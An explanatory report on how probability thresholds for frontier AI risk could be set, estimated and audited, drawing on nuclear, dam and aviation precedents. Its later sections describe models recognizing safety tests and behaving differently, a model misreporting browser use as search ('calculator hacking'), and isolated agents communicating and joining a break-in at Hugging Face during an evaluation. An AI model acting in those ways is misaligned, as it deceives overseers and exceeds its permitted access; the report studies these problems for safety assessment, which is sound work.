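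*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff of the research organization SaferAI, adds safeguards to this calculation. It pairs each "key risk indicator", such as a score on a set of hacking tasks, with a "key control indicator", which measures how well the safeguards work. In the blackout example, the developer could release the more capable model only if its safeguards blocked three-quarters of the help that criminals would otherwise get. Any two of the permitted risk, the model's capability and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. Under the framework, a developer that cannot make its safeguards strong enough should stop development until it can.

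Experts would connect test scores to real harm. For example, a panel might judge which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points, and those tasks would then become the test.

Koessler and colleagues cite American nuclear regulation as a precedent for using risk thresholds indirectly. That precedent shows that a derived threshold can go out of date. The NRC kept its limit for large early releases even after new simulations cast doubt on the death estimate behind it. The inputs to an AI threshold, such as the number of capable criminals and the quality of a city's defences, will probably change faster.

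In 2024, according to Koessler and colleagues, developers mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make a capability threshold too lax, but it can also make one too strict, since a dangerous capability does little harm if nobody who would misuse it has access to the model.

### Whether to state a probability at all

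The main advantage of a risk threshold is that it concerns the harm itself. A developer might set one capability threshold for hacking and another for biological weapons without noticing that the second permits a hundred times as many expected deaths. Expressing both risks in the same unit would reveal the difference, although Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would reveal it.

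They also argue that choosing a number in advance prevents motivated reasoning, because a developer that has just spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. A risk threshold also lets developers look for cheaper or better safeguards, since it does not prescribe particular ones.

The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in a country's defences.

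A threshold also gives developers a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a scenario to different assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps attackers obtain a pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it. This makes it harder for anyone to steer the overall risk estimate, but it doesn't help if all the assessors share a mistaken assumption.

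Some critics object that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its developers to be responsible for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues would therefore limit which harms a threshold covers. It could include harm to users and harm by malicious actors, for example, but not harm from job losses.

"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (Koessler et al., 2024) concludes that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. An estimate above the threshold might oblige a developer to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. The paper would also let a developer keep a capability threshold that seemed too lax given the risk estimate, if the capability was very beneficial or there were good reasons to distrust the estimate. This exception defeats much of the purpose of committing in advance, because a developer with a finished model can usually find some reason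 to distrust an unwelcome estimate. Publishing the estimate and the reasons for overriding it would reduce this problem.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) accepts that risk thresholds are the most directly linked to harm, but prefers capability thresholds as "an effective compromise" for now. The paper points out that aviation regulators had empirical data and well-understood types of failure, whereas AI may fail in ways nobody has seen.

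That contrast is partly fair, because engineers can count how often pumps and generators fail, and an AI model has no comparable parts. But aviation's limit of 1 in a billion rests on a rough estimate and an assumed number of failure conditions, and the NRC adopted its safety goals when American power reactors had had only one major core melt. The agency published its numbers despite the shortage of data, which was a reason to make them goals instead of limits.

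Capability thresholds also have gaps. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that tests of a model alone reveal little about some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights. They also find that developers judge each type of risk separately and rarely explain how to combine the risks. American regulators once did the same for rocket launches, with separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. According to Koessler and colleagues, they later replaced these with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which left the total about the same. No equivalent combined limit exists for an AI model that might help hackers, help terrorists and escape its developer's control.

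### The numbers proposed so far

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked developers to prove that they could reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to 1 in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". He made this request in a statement for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). In testimony on 2 December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that people would accept a risk of human extinction of about 1 in 100 million a year, and compared this with the risk from asteroids.

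The other published figures are examples or historical comparisons:

| Who | Harm | Figure | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, in the safety index | Loss of control of AI | 1 in 100 million | One year | Reactor requirements |
| Russell, in testimony | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million | One year | Natural risks such as asteroids |
| Campos and colleagues | A language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure | 10 percent | One year | None: an example of how to word a limit |
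| Koessler and colleagues | A model's instructions help someone acquire a biological weapon | Increase of 0.01 percent | Not stated | None: an example of a risk a company might be accepting |
| Compton, cited by Max Tegmark | An atomic bomb ignites the atmosphere | 1 in 3 million | One test | Physics calculation |

The 10 percent in the third row is not a recommendation. At that rate, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be about 65 percent.

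Russell's comparison with nuclear reactors does not explain why he chose a limit of 1 in 100 million. Even the NRC's guideline for large releases, 1 in a million per reactor-year, was 100 times laxer, and it was never a requirement. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports a fuller version of the argument, in which people accept a 1 in a million yearly risk of a meltdown because the benefit is clear and engineers can quantify the safeguards. This argument supports demanding a much lower probability for extinction, but it does not show how much lower.

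The asteroid comparison fits the number better, though the physicists who discussed collider safety put the asteroid risk closer to 1 in a billion a year. Kent's objection to using natural risks to justify avoidable ones also applies to the comparison. With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 100 million yearly chance of extinction amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. Developers would find this limit extraordinarily strict, but it allows 80,000 times as many expected deaths a year as the Bureau of Reclamation's guideline for a dam.

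Two details would need to be settled before anyone could apply Russell's limit. Losing control of AI might not lead to extinction, and if it did so only 1 time in 10, his first version would limit the risk of extinction to 1 in a billion. It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each developer or to all of them together. Ten developers that each just met it would create a combined risk of 1 in 10 million a year.

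According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has asked developers to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who said in an interview that he had approved the first atomic bomb test in 1945 after calculating that the chance of a runaway reaction was slightly less than 1 in 3 million. Other accounts of the interview give the figure as three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, the first figure means roughly 770 expected deaths and the second nearly 7,000.

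Tegmark's own estimate of the probability for highly advanced AI was 90 percent. He argued that if several companies calculated the probability and agreed on the result, this would create the political will for global safety rules. An estimate as high as his might have that effect, but if the companies agreed on 1 in 10,000, governments would still have to decide whether that was too high.

People often confuse estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe with risk thresholds. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned in September 2026 that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent or more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some of these researchers mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. The estimates run as high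 as 99.99 percent, the figure given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

Many such estimates also don't specify a time period, which makes them hard to compare with a yearly limit. A 10 percent risk of extinction spread evenly over 50 years would be about 1 in 475 a year, or 210,000 times Russell's limit. If all of it fell within one year, it would be 10 million times the limit.

### What frameworks and laws require

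The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys its members' policies as they stood in June 2025. Most of these policies have two stages. A model first crosses a capability threshold, such as Meta's example of "PhD level proficiency in biology". The developer then decides whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model or continue training.

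The second stage does not use a probability. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Anthropic requires an assessment of whether they are adequate. Like "adequate protection" in American nuclear law, these phrases leave the acceptable level of risk to the judgement of whoever applies them, but here the developer applies them to its own product.

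Severity is only slightly better defined. The Forum says developers have no standard definition of catastrophic harm, but describes it as severe harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage. For comparison, it cites Britain's national risk register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored one developer 4 percent on setting a risk tolerance, its term for the most risk a company will accept. The developer had promised to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either word, and had set no criterion for misaligned AI. It had explained that the science of assessing AI risk was still developing. The assessors replied that the company would be operating with some tolerance anyway, so it should publish that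 tolerance.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers to set criteria for accepting risk and to add a safety margin. The margin must allow for the possibility that a model becomes more capable after testing, that the tests failed to bring out its full abilities, and that users get around the safeguards. Developers must also explain in writing why they decided to go ahead.

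The code does not set an acceptable level of risk, and it allows developers to express their estimates in words. One developer may call a risk "moderate", while another gives a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. An outsider cannot tell which estimate is higher. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers often leave out the safety margin.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law sets a numeric threshold for the severity of the harm but not for its probability, so a developer and a victim's lawyer could reasonably disagree about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is material.

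In the United States, minimum standards for AI developers' internal controls are due in January 2027. The standards could require each developer to state its own probability threshold, even if they don't set one for all developers.

### Added risk and total risk

A risk threshold can limit the total risk of a harm or only the risk that a new model adds. Developers mostly consider added risk, but they measure it from different starting points. The Frontier Model Forum describes these policies, again as of June 2025:

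| Developer | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The world as it was in 2023, for the first assessment of a model. It may reconsider its safeguards if another developer reaches the same capability without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if another company has released a similar system without comparable protection, provided this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk |
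| Google | May follow its own protocols only if other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta | What people can already do with existing tools, including other advanced models |
| Microsoft | Tools and information already available, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools |

If the starting point moves, risk can build up without any model crossing a threshold. In the blackout example, a model may add at most 0.5 percentage points. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model adds 0.4 points to the existing risk. Every model passes, but the yearly risk rises from 2 percent to 6 percent. With a fixed starting point, the second model would have failed, because the first two models together add 0.8 points. The Forum calls this build-up "risk creep", and Ziosi and colleagues describe it as a "boiling frog" problem.

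The argument for updating the baseline over time is that criminals who can already download one capable model gain little from a second, so a careful developer that withheld its own model would lose business without making anyone much safer. The Forum also notes that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a baseline from 2023 will gradually become outdated.

This argument works much better for misuse than for loss of control. A new hacking tool may only replace an existing one, but each additional system that might escape its developers adds to the chance of an escape. Koessler and colleagues accordingly recommend limiting added risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for dangers it creates. They also warn against counting the models that competitors are expected to release, because each developer could then justify recklessness by predicting that others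 would be reckless. In 1967, Bruce Murray and his colleagues reasoned similarly about Soviet probes to Mars.

The NRC staff's 1997 guidance on changes to reactors takes into account both the risk a change adds and the total risk. An AI regulator could do the same by permitting small additions until the estimated total reached a ceiling. No single developer could estimate that total, because much of the risk would come from other companies' models.

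### The three older methods applied to AI

The methods used to choose the Mars, reactor and dam limits can each be used to set a limit on the probability that AI causes human extinction. The figures below are illustrations, and nobody has proposed them as limits.

Suppose governments accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction from all AI over 50 years, divided equally among the models released. If ten developers each release four advanced models a year, there will be 2,000 models, and each may carry a risk of 1 in 2 million. If 50 developers each release ten a year, the limit for each of the 25,000 models falls to 1 in 25 million.

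Sagan and Coleman knew what counted as a lander, but for AI, someone would have to decide whether to count an updated version of a model, a model that a company uses only internally, or a modified copy of one that anyone can download. Dividing a risk limit among models also assumes that they pose separate risks. If developers all train their models in similar ways, one undiscovered flaw could affect every model, and the total risk would depend much more on that flaw than on the number of models.

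The NRC's rule allows a reactor to add 0.1 percent to its neighbours' everyday risk of prompt death, or 5 in 10 million a year. An AI system with that yearly chance of killing everyone would meet this limit, even though it would cause 4,000 expected deaths a year and carry about a 1 in 20,000 chance of extinction over a century. Like any limit on individual risk, the comparison does not account for how many people die at once.

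The NRC's 0.1 percent rule could instead be applied to natural extinction risk. If asteroids pose a 1 in a billion yearly risk of extinction, the limit for AI would be 1 in a trillion per year, which is 500,000 times stricter. Russell's proposal also starts from natural extinction risks, but it would let AI add as much risk as they pose, rather than a thousandth as much.

Some rules lower the allowed annual probability of an accident as the number of deaths rises. If the Australian limit for existing dams is extended to the deaths of everyone alive, it becomes 1 in 8 trillion a year, the same as under the Bureau of Reclamation's rule. The Dutch nuclear limit that Koessler and colleagues cite falls with the square of the number of deaths (a slope of −2), so it would be about 1 in 64 billion trillion a year. The 1994 version of the Australian limit stopped falling at 1 in a million a year,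 so that would also be its limit for extinction.

| Method | Permitted yearly chance of extinction from all AI | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 1 in 1,000 over 50 years | 1 in 50,000 | 160,000 |
| Dam line, flat below 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 0.1 percent of accidental death risk | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
| 0.1 percent of asteroid risk | 1 in a trillion | 0.008 |
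| Dam line without a cut-off | 1 in 8 trillion | 0.001 |

The strictest limit in the table is 160 million times lower than the laxest. Most of the spread comes from choices that the original regulators never had to make for extinction, such as which everyday risk to compare it with and whether the line should ever stop falling. Anyone who borrows a method from another industry must therefore still decide how bad extinction is.

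The older numbers are more useful for smaller disasters. California's law concerns incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries but sets no probability for them. HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people at an industrial site is 1 in 5,000 a year. The Australian line gives 1 in 50,000 for an existing dam and 1 in 500,000 for a new one. A regulator could choose a probability from this range, but would have to specify whether it applied to each model, each developer or the whole industry.

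Limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people vary widely, according to a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues. Under a British limit for transporting dangerous goods, a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and 1 in a million is acceptable. Under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels, 1 in a billion is unacceptable and 1 in 100 billion is acceptable. A developer free to copy any existing standard could choose between limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

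### Who should choose the number

Almost everyone who has written about who should set risk thresholds thinks that developers should not have the final say. Koessler and colleagues prefer regulators because a company profits from releasing a model while other people bear much of the risk. Campos and colleagues want regulators to use a democratic process, and the Frontier Model Forum calls for "inclusive public discourse". Stuart Russell asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence" (NDTV, *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*).

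Developers already accept some level of risk with each release, whether or not anyone has written it down. Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want each company to publish its risk tolerance, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. Publishing these tolerances would be better than keeping them private, since critics could compare the numbers. But the least cautious company would be free to choose the highest one, and the policies of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all allowed them to respond to what competitors do.

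A national regulator would have a clearer mandate but would represent only some of the people at risk. The government that sets the limit for a dam usually answers to the people living below it, but an AI system could do harm anywhere. An American agency choosing a limit on the probability of extinction would answer to about 4 percent of the people affected. COSPAR dealt with a similar problem by dividing one total probability among countries, but it could not enforce the shares.

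Whoever decides will also need a way to weigh benefits. Koessler and colleagues found few regulators that had done this systematically. Maritime regulators, an exception, used airlines' revenue to estimate aviation's economic benefit for each death it risks, then applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a company that helped cure a disease might collect only a small part of the benefit.

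Such a calculation could permit a large risk if it simply compared lives saved with lives lost. If AI saved a million lives a year, a 1 in 8,000 yearly risk of killing all eight billion people would cancel the benefit, so any lower risk would be acceptable. That limit is more than six times the laxest figure in the table. The result depends on ignoring everyone who would otherwise be born later, and on assuming that people would accept a gamble with the whole species as readily as many small ones. Koessler and colleagues recommend a wider margin of safety for irreversible harms but, like HSE, give no formula for it.

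Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for panels that would include members of the public. Such a panel could decide how much risk is acceptable without settling whether the risk from AI is 1 percent or 90 percent. It could make that decision before seeing any estimate, as Kent thought someone should have done for the Brookhaven collider, and before a developer has a finished model waiting for approval.

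## How an AI risk figure could be estimated and checked

Analysts can estimate AI risk much as they do reactor risk, by assigning a probability to each step in a sequence that leads to harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They estimated the annual damage in dollars, first without useful help from AI for criminals and then with it. Several of these researchers work at SaferAI, as do most of Campos's group.

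### A ransomware model, step by step

In their most fully documented scenario, gangs of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, copy their data, lock the originals and demand money. Without AI, the estimate has four factors:

| Factor | Best guess | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | Counts of known ransomware groups, narrowed down by assumed shares |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | A compromise between estimates of 150, 350 and 400 |
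| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4 percent | Nine steps multiplied together, each judged at least 50 percent likely |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $650,000 to recover, plus an average ransom of $165,000 |

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Each factor contains further judgements. To estimate the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues started with about 200 of this size. They assumed that 40 percent attack companies like these, that 40 percent of those both copy and lock the data, and that 29 percent of the remainder get in through a flaw in software exposed to the internet. That leaves 9, which they rounded to 10. They admitted that their sources disagreed about the share that both copy and lock data, and took the figure that was easiest to use. If the true share were 80 percent, the estimated damage would double.

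The overall chance of success is just as sensitive to the estimate for each step. If nine steps each work 74 percent of the time, the overall chance is about 7 percent. At 80 percent each, it is 13 percent, and few experts could say whether 74 or 80 percent was right.

To account for AI, the team used two public sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, with 40 tasks each. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to suppose that criminals had an AI that could complete a given task and every easier one. The experts then estimated how many gangs would attack, how often, and with what chance of success at each step. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. Each gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range, then discussed the answers with the others and revised them.

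This took 50 sets of estimates per expert for a single scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model play five imaginary specialists instead. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, to compare them with the human ones. A computer drew values at random from the experts' ranges, multiplied them, and repeated this 100,000 times. The simulated experts' results for ransomware were:

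| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that completes the hardest tasks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

For the 2025 models, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. AI may still have made a difference even though the most likely figure, $103 million, is almost the same as the $102 million estimate without AI. The $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a higher average, while the $102 million is a product of best guesses. Suppose a regulator let AI add at most $100 million a year to the damage in this scenario. At the bottom of the range, AI would have reduced the damage, and at the top it would have added 16 times the limit.

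The human experts expected much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts concluded that the AI of 2025 would reduce the damage. This was partly because the simulated experts' ranges were narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which cut off high-damage outcomes and lowered the average.

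The link between test scores and crime is the weakest part of the model. Neither set of tests covers negotiating a ransom, so the team used Cybench for that step because some of its tasks involve encryption. They also assumed that criminals can bypass every safeguard and that defenders do not improve. Both assumptions raise the estimate, while leaving out new kinds of attack lowers it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

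The model is more useful for finding where people disagree. Someone who thinks $103 million is too high can say which factor is wrong and by how much. They can't do that when a developer calls a risk "moderate". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by other researchers, also uses Bayesian networks, diagrams that link each probability to the ones it depends on.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

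For harms that begin with a model's output, researchers can measure how often the model does something dangerous. The main difficulty is that developers test with hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

At Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the fact that a model's answer to the same query varies. A query that gets a refusal almost every time may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They estimated this chance for each test query, looked at the ten highest values, and found that the highest value grows in a regular way as the number of queries increases. In an invented example of the pattern, the number of zeros halves with each tenfold increase:

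| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer from the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, the method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they give developers false confidence.

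Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a million-fold extrapolation, a thousand times beyond the range they checked. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source, but the researchers point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that people may start using it in new ways.

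Sampling the same query repeatedly takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a shortcut called importance sampling, which draws samples from a second model that gives harmful answers more often. If the second model gives a certain harmful answer 1 time in 10, and the model under test is 1,000 times less likely to give it, the probability for the model under test is 1 in 10,000. A few hundred samples can then replace tens of thousands. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt similar methods from statistical physics.

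In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) estimated more directly how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. A third model graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model in the same way. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rates.

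The worst forecast for the GPT-5.4 model was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Overall, their forecasts for this model were no better than assuming that it would misbehave as often as the previous model. The forecasts were better where behaviour had changed, correctly predicting the direction of 84 percent of the larger changes.

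The method cannot detect the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of including one, but a service with a billion conversations a day would have 100 a day. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes estimating the chance of increasingly severe behaviour under a stated set of prompts. The estimate is precise for those prompts, which may differ from the ones people send.

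### Why AI trials are not like reactor-years

AI can violate all three conditions of the 3/n rule: a constant chance of failure, independent trials, and trials that resemble future use.

The chance of failure changes because the models change. Williams and colleagues studied four successive models released within about seven months. A chatbot's record may therefore concern a model that its developer has already replaced, whereas a dam's record from last year is evidence about the same dam this year.

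Copies of an AI system that share a flaw may not fail independently. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with computer tools, for one day without trouble. If the copies failed independently, this would show that each fails on fewer than about 1 day in 3,300. But if they share a flaw that appears only when a certain software update arrives, and it did not arrive that day, the 10,000 copies amount to a single trial of a day without the update, and they may all fail together when it comes.

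Attempts to get round an AI model's safeguards are also not independent, because attackers learn from earlier attempts. Unlike floods, attackers look for weaknesses and tell each other what works. Ten thousand failed attempts are poor evidence about the next one if somebody has just published a method that succeeds.

The third condition fails if a model recognizes a test and behaves differently in it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the models scored between 76 and 89 percent. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best.

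Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified 98.9 to 100 percent of OpenAI's usual tests as tests, compared with about 5 percent of real conversations. The model seemed to rely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Simulated deployments looked much more like real use and were harder to recognize as tests, which is a strong argument for using them.

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another that found at most small effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as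 its developers intend, because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

Tests can provide much less evidence if the model recognizes them. Suppose testers run 3,000 tests without a failure, which would normally show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the model recognizes 99 percent of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 30 are informative. They show that the failure rate in real use is below about 1 in 10.

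### What the incidents of 2026 can show

Counting incidents in real use avoids some of these problems. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published six cases of misbehaving agents, the first under a new disclosure framework. By 16 October the total was 19, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the latest four included two that OpenAI rated critical but did not discover or disclose until months later.

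OpenAI has not said how many tasks its agents performed in that time, so nobody outside the company can turn the 19 cases into a rate. If the agents performed a million tasks, the rate is about 1 in 53,000, and if they performed a billion, it is about 1 in 53 million. Reactor analysts know how many reactor-years to divide by, though they can disagree about which accidents to count.

The number of incidents is uncertain too. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. If 19,000 of OpenAI's proved to be incidents, any rate based on 19 would be a thousand times too low. Because the critical cases took time to find, a small count for recent months may also only mean that some incidents have not been found yet.

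A single event can also involve many agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. Counting this as 700 separate failures would greatly overstate the amount of independent evidence, as counting the three Fukushima meltdowns separately does, but counting it as one failure would hide how far the behaviour spread.

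The record is still good enough to rule out some very low estimates. If a developer had put the chance of agents breaking into another company's systems at 1 in 10,000 a year, the July attack would be strong evidence that the estimate was wrong. The incidents are weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, because somebody would also have to estimate how often a break-in leads to one.

### Whether to publish a number anyway

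SaferAI proposes estimating the risk and publishing the result despite this uncertainty. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, written by its staff, uses a typical disagreement between two people to illustrate the risk tolerance hidden in a capability threshold. One person considers a model too dangerous because it could enable an attack that kills over a million people. The other puts the chance at 5 percent and finds that acceptable. That amounts to at least 50,000 expected deaths, a figure that would never come up in a dispute about test scores. SaferAI also points to nuclear power, where early risk estimates were poor, but publishing them exposed the methods to criticism and led to better ones.

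In the nuclear case, the *Reactor Safety Study* understated its own uncertainty. A developer that published only the ransomware model's figure of $103 million would repeat that mistake. Publishing the whole range, $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, avoids it, but a range that wide will rarely show whether an AI model is above or below a threshold.

Many developers prefer capability thresholds backed by a structured safety argument, often called a safety case. The developer makes a claim, such as that a model cannot help an amateur build a weapon, and gives evidence for it. It may add that safeguards would stop the model from helping even if it could. Anthropic's March 2025 framework required a case that a model was well short of the relevant threshold. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required a company body to approve a safety case before the general release of a model that had reached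 a threshold. Reviewers can challenge each claim separately, and the developer does not have to estimate an overall probability of harm.

Tests show only the minimum a model can do. Someone may later get more out of it with better instructions or further training, so failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A safety argument also has some chance of being wrong, and if the developer never estimates that chance, readers may take it to be zero. Independent layers of evidence help, as they did for the Large Hadron Collider, but a model that recognizes when it is being tested could make several layers unreliable at once.

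In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) review five safety frameworks from AI developers, the latest from March 2025, and argue that developers claim far more in them than the evidence supports. None of the frameworks stated how much risk would be acceptable after safeguards, and none provided for estimating probabilities. They listed foreseeable dangers and treated all others as negligible.

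Collman and colleagues' clearest example is persuasion. Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand the risks of highly persuasive models well enough to include them in its commitments. In the same framework, it promised a compelling case that no threat it had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that when a danger is poorly understood, developers should assign it a wide range of probabilities, including high ones. They want developers to publish numbers for known and unknown dangers, even if the numbers are guesses, and they expect that companies making honest estimates would find that they should stop building more powerful models.

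A developer could object that a number for unknown dangers would have no evidence behind it and that critics would reject any number. Collman and colleagues accept that critics would reject it and say that drawing such criticism is largely the purpose of publishing. The lack of evidence is harder to dismiss, since a company could guess 1 in a million as easily as 1 in 10. Their own central claim, that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, also has no calculation behind it. But they are right that leaving a danger out of the total amounts to estimating its probability as zero.

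### What outside auditors could check

The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors to examine their controls by the end of the month, according to Reuters. The commitments are voluntary, and the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month after that deadline. Existing international standards offer limited help because most of them, as Ziosi and colleagues note, were written for AI systems with a single narrow purpose.

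Auditors could begin by collecting a developer's predicted rates of misbehaviour before a release and comparing them with the real rates afterwards. Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could make such predictions without a company's private data, using 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. Relying on these instead of private data raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions of which of two models would behave worse were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An auditor with access to recent conversations should therefore do considerably better than an outsider.

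Auditors could also measure how easily a model recognizes the developer's safety tests. Li and colleagues designed a method for this to work without access to the model's internal workings. If a model identifies nearly every test, auditors could reject a clean result until the developer makes the tests more realistic.

Auditors could check a risk model like the ransomware one by giving the same questions to a second panel of experts and publishing both sets of answers. They could check a safety argument by hiring people to look for a counterexample to each claim. A large difference between the panels' answers, or a single counterexample, could show that the developer had been too confident.

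Access to the incident record would help most. Auditors could publish the number of agent tasks, the number of incidents by severity, and the time between each incident and its discovery. They could also look for missed incidents by reading a random sample of unflagged runs. If there were 10 million unflagged runs and auditors found no incidents in a sample of 3,000, there could still be up to about 10,000 missed incidents. To reduce that bound to 10, they would have to examine about 3 million runs. They could do this only with automated graders, and would then need to measure the graders' own errors.
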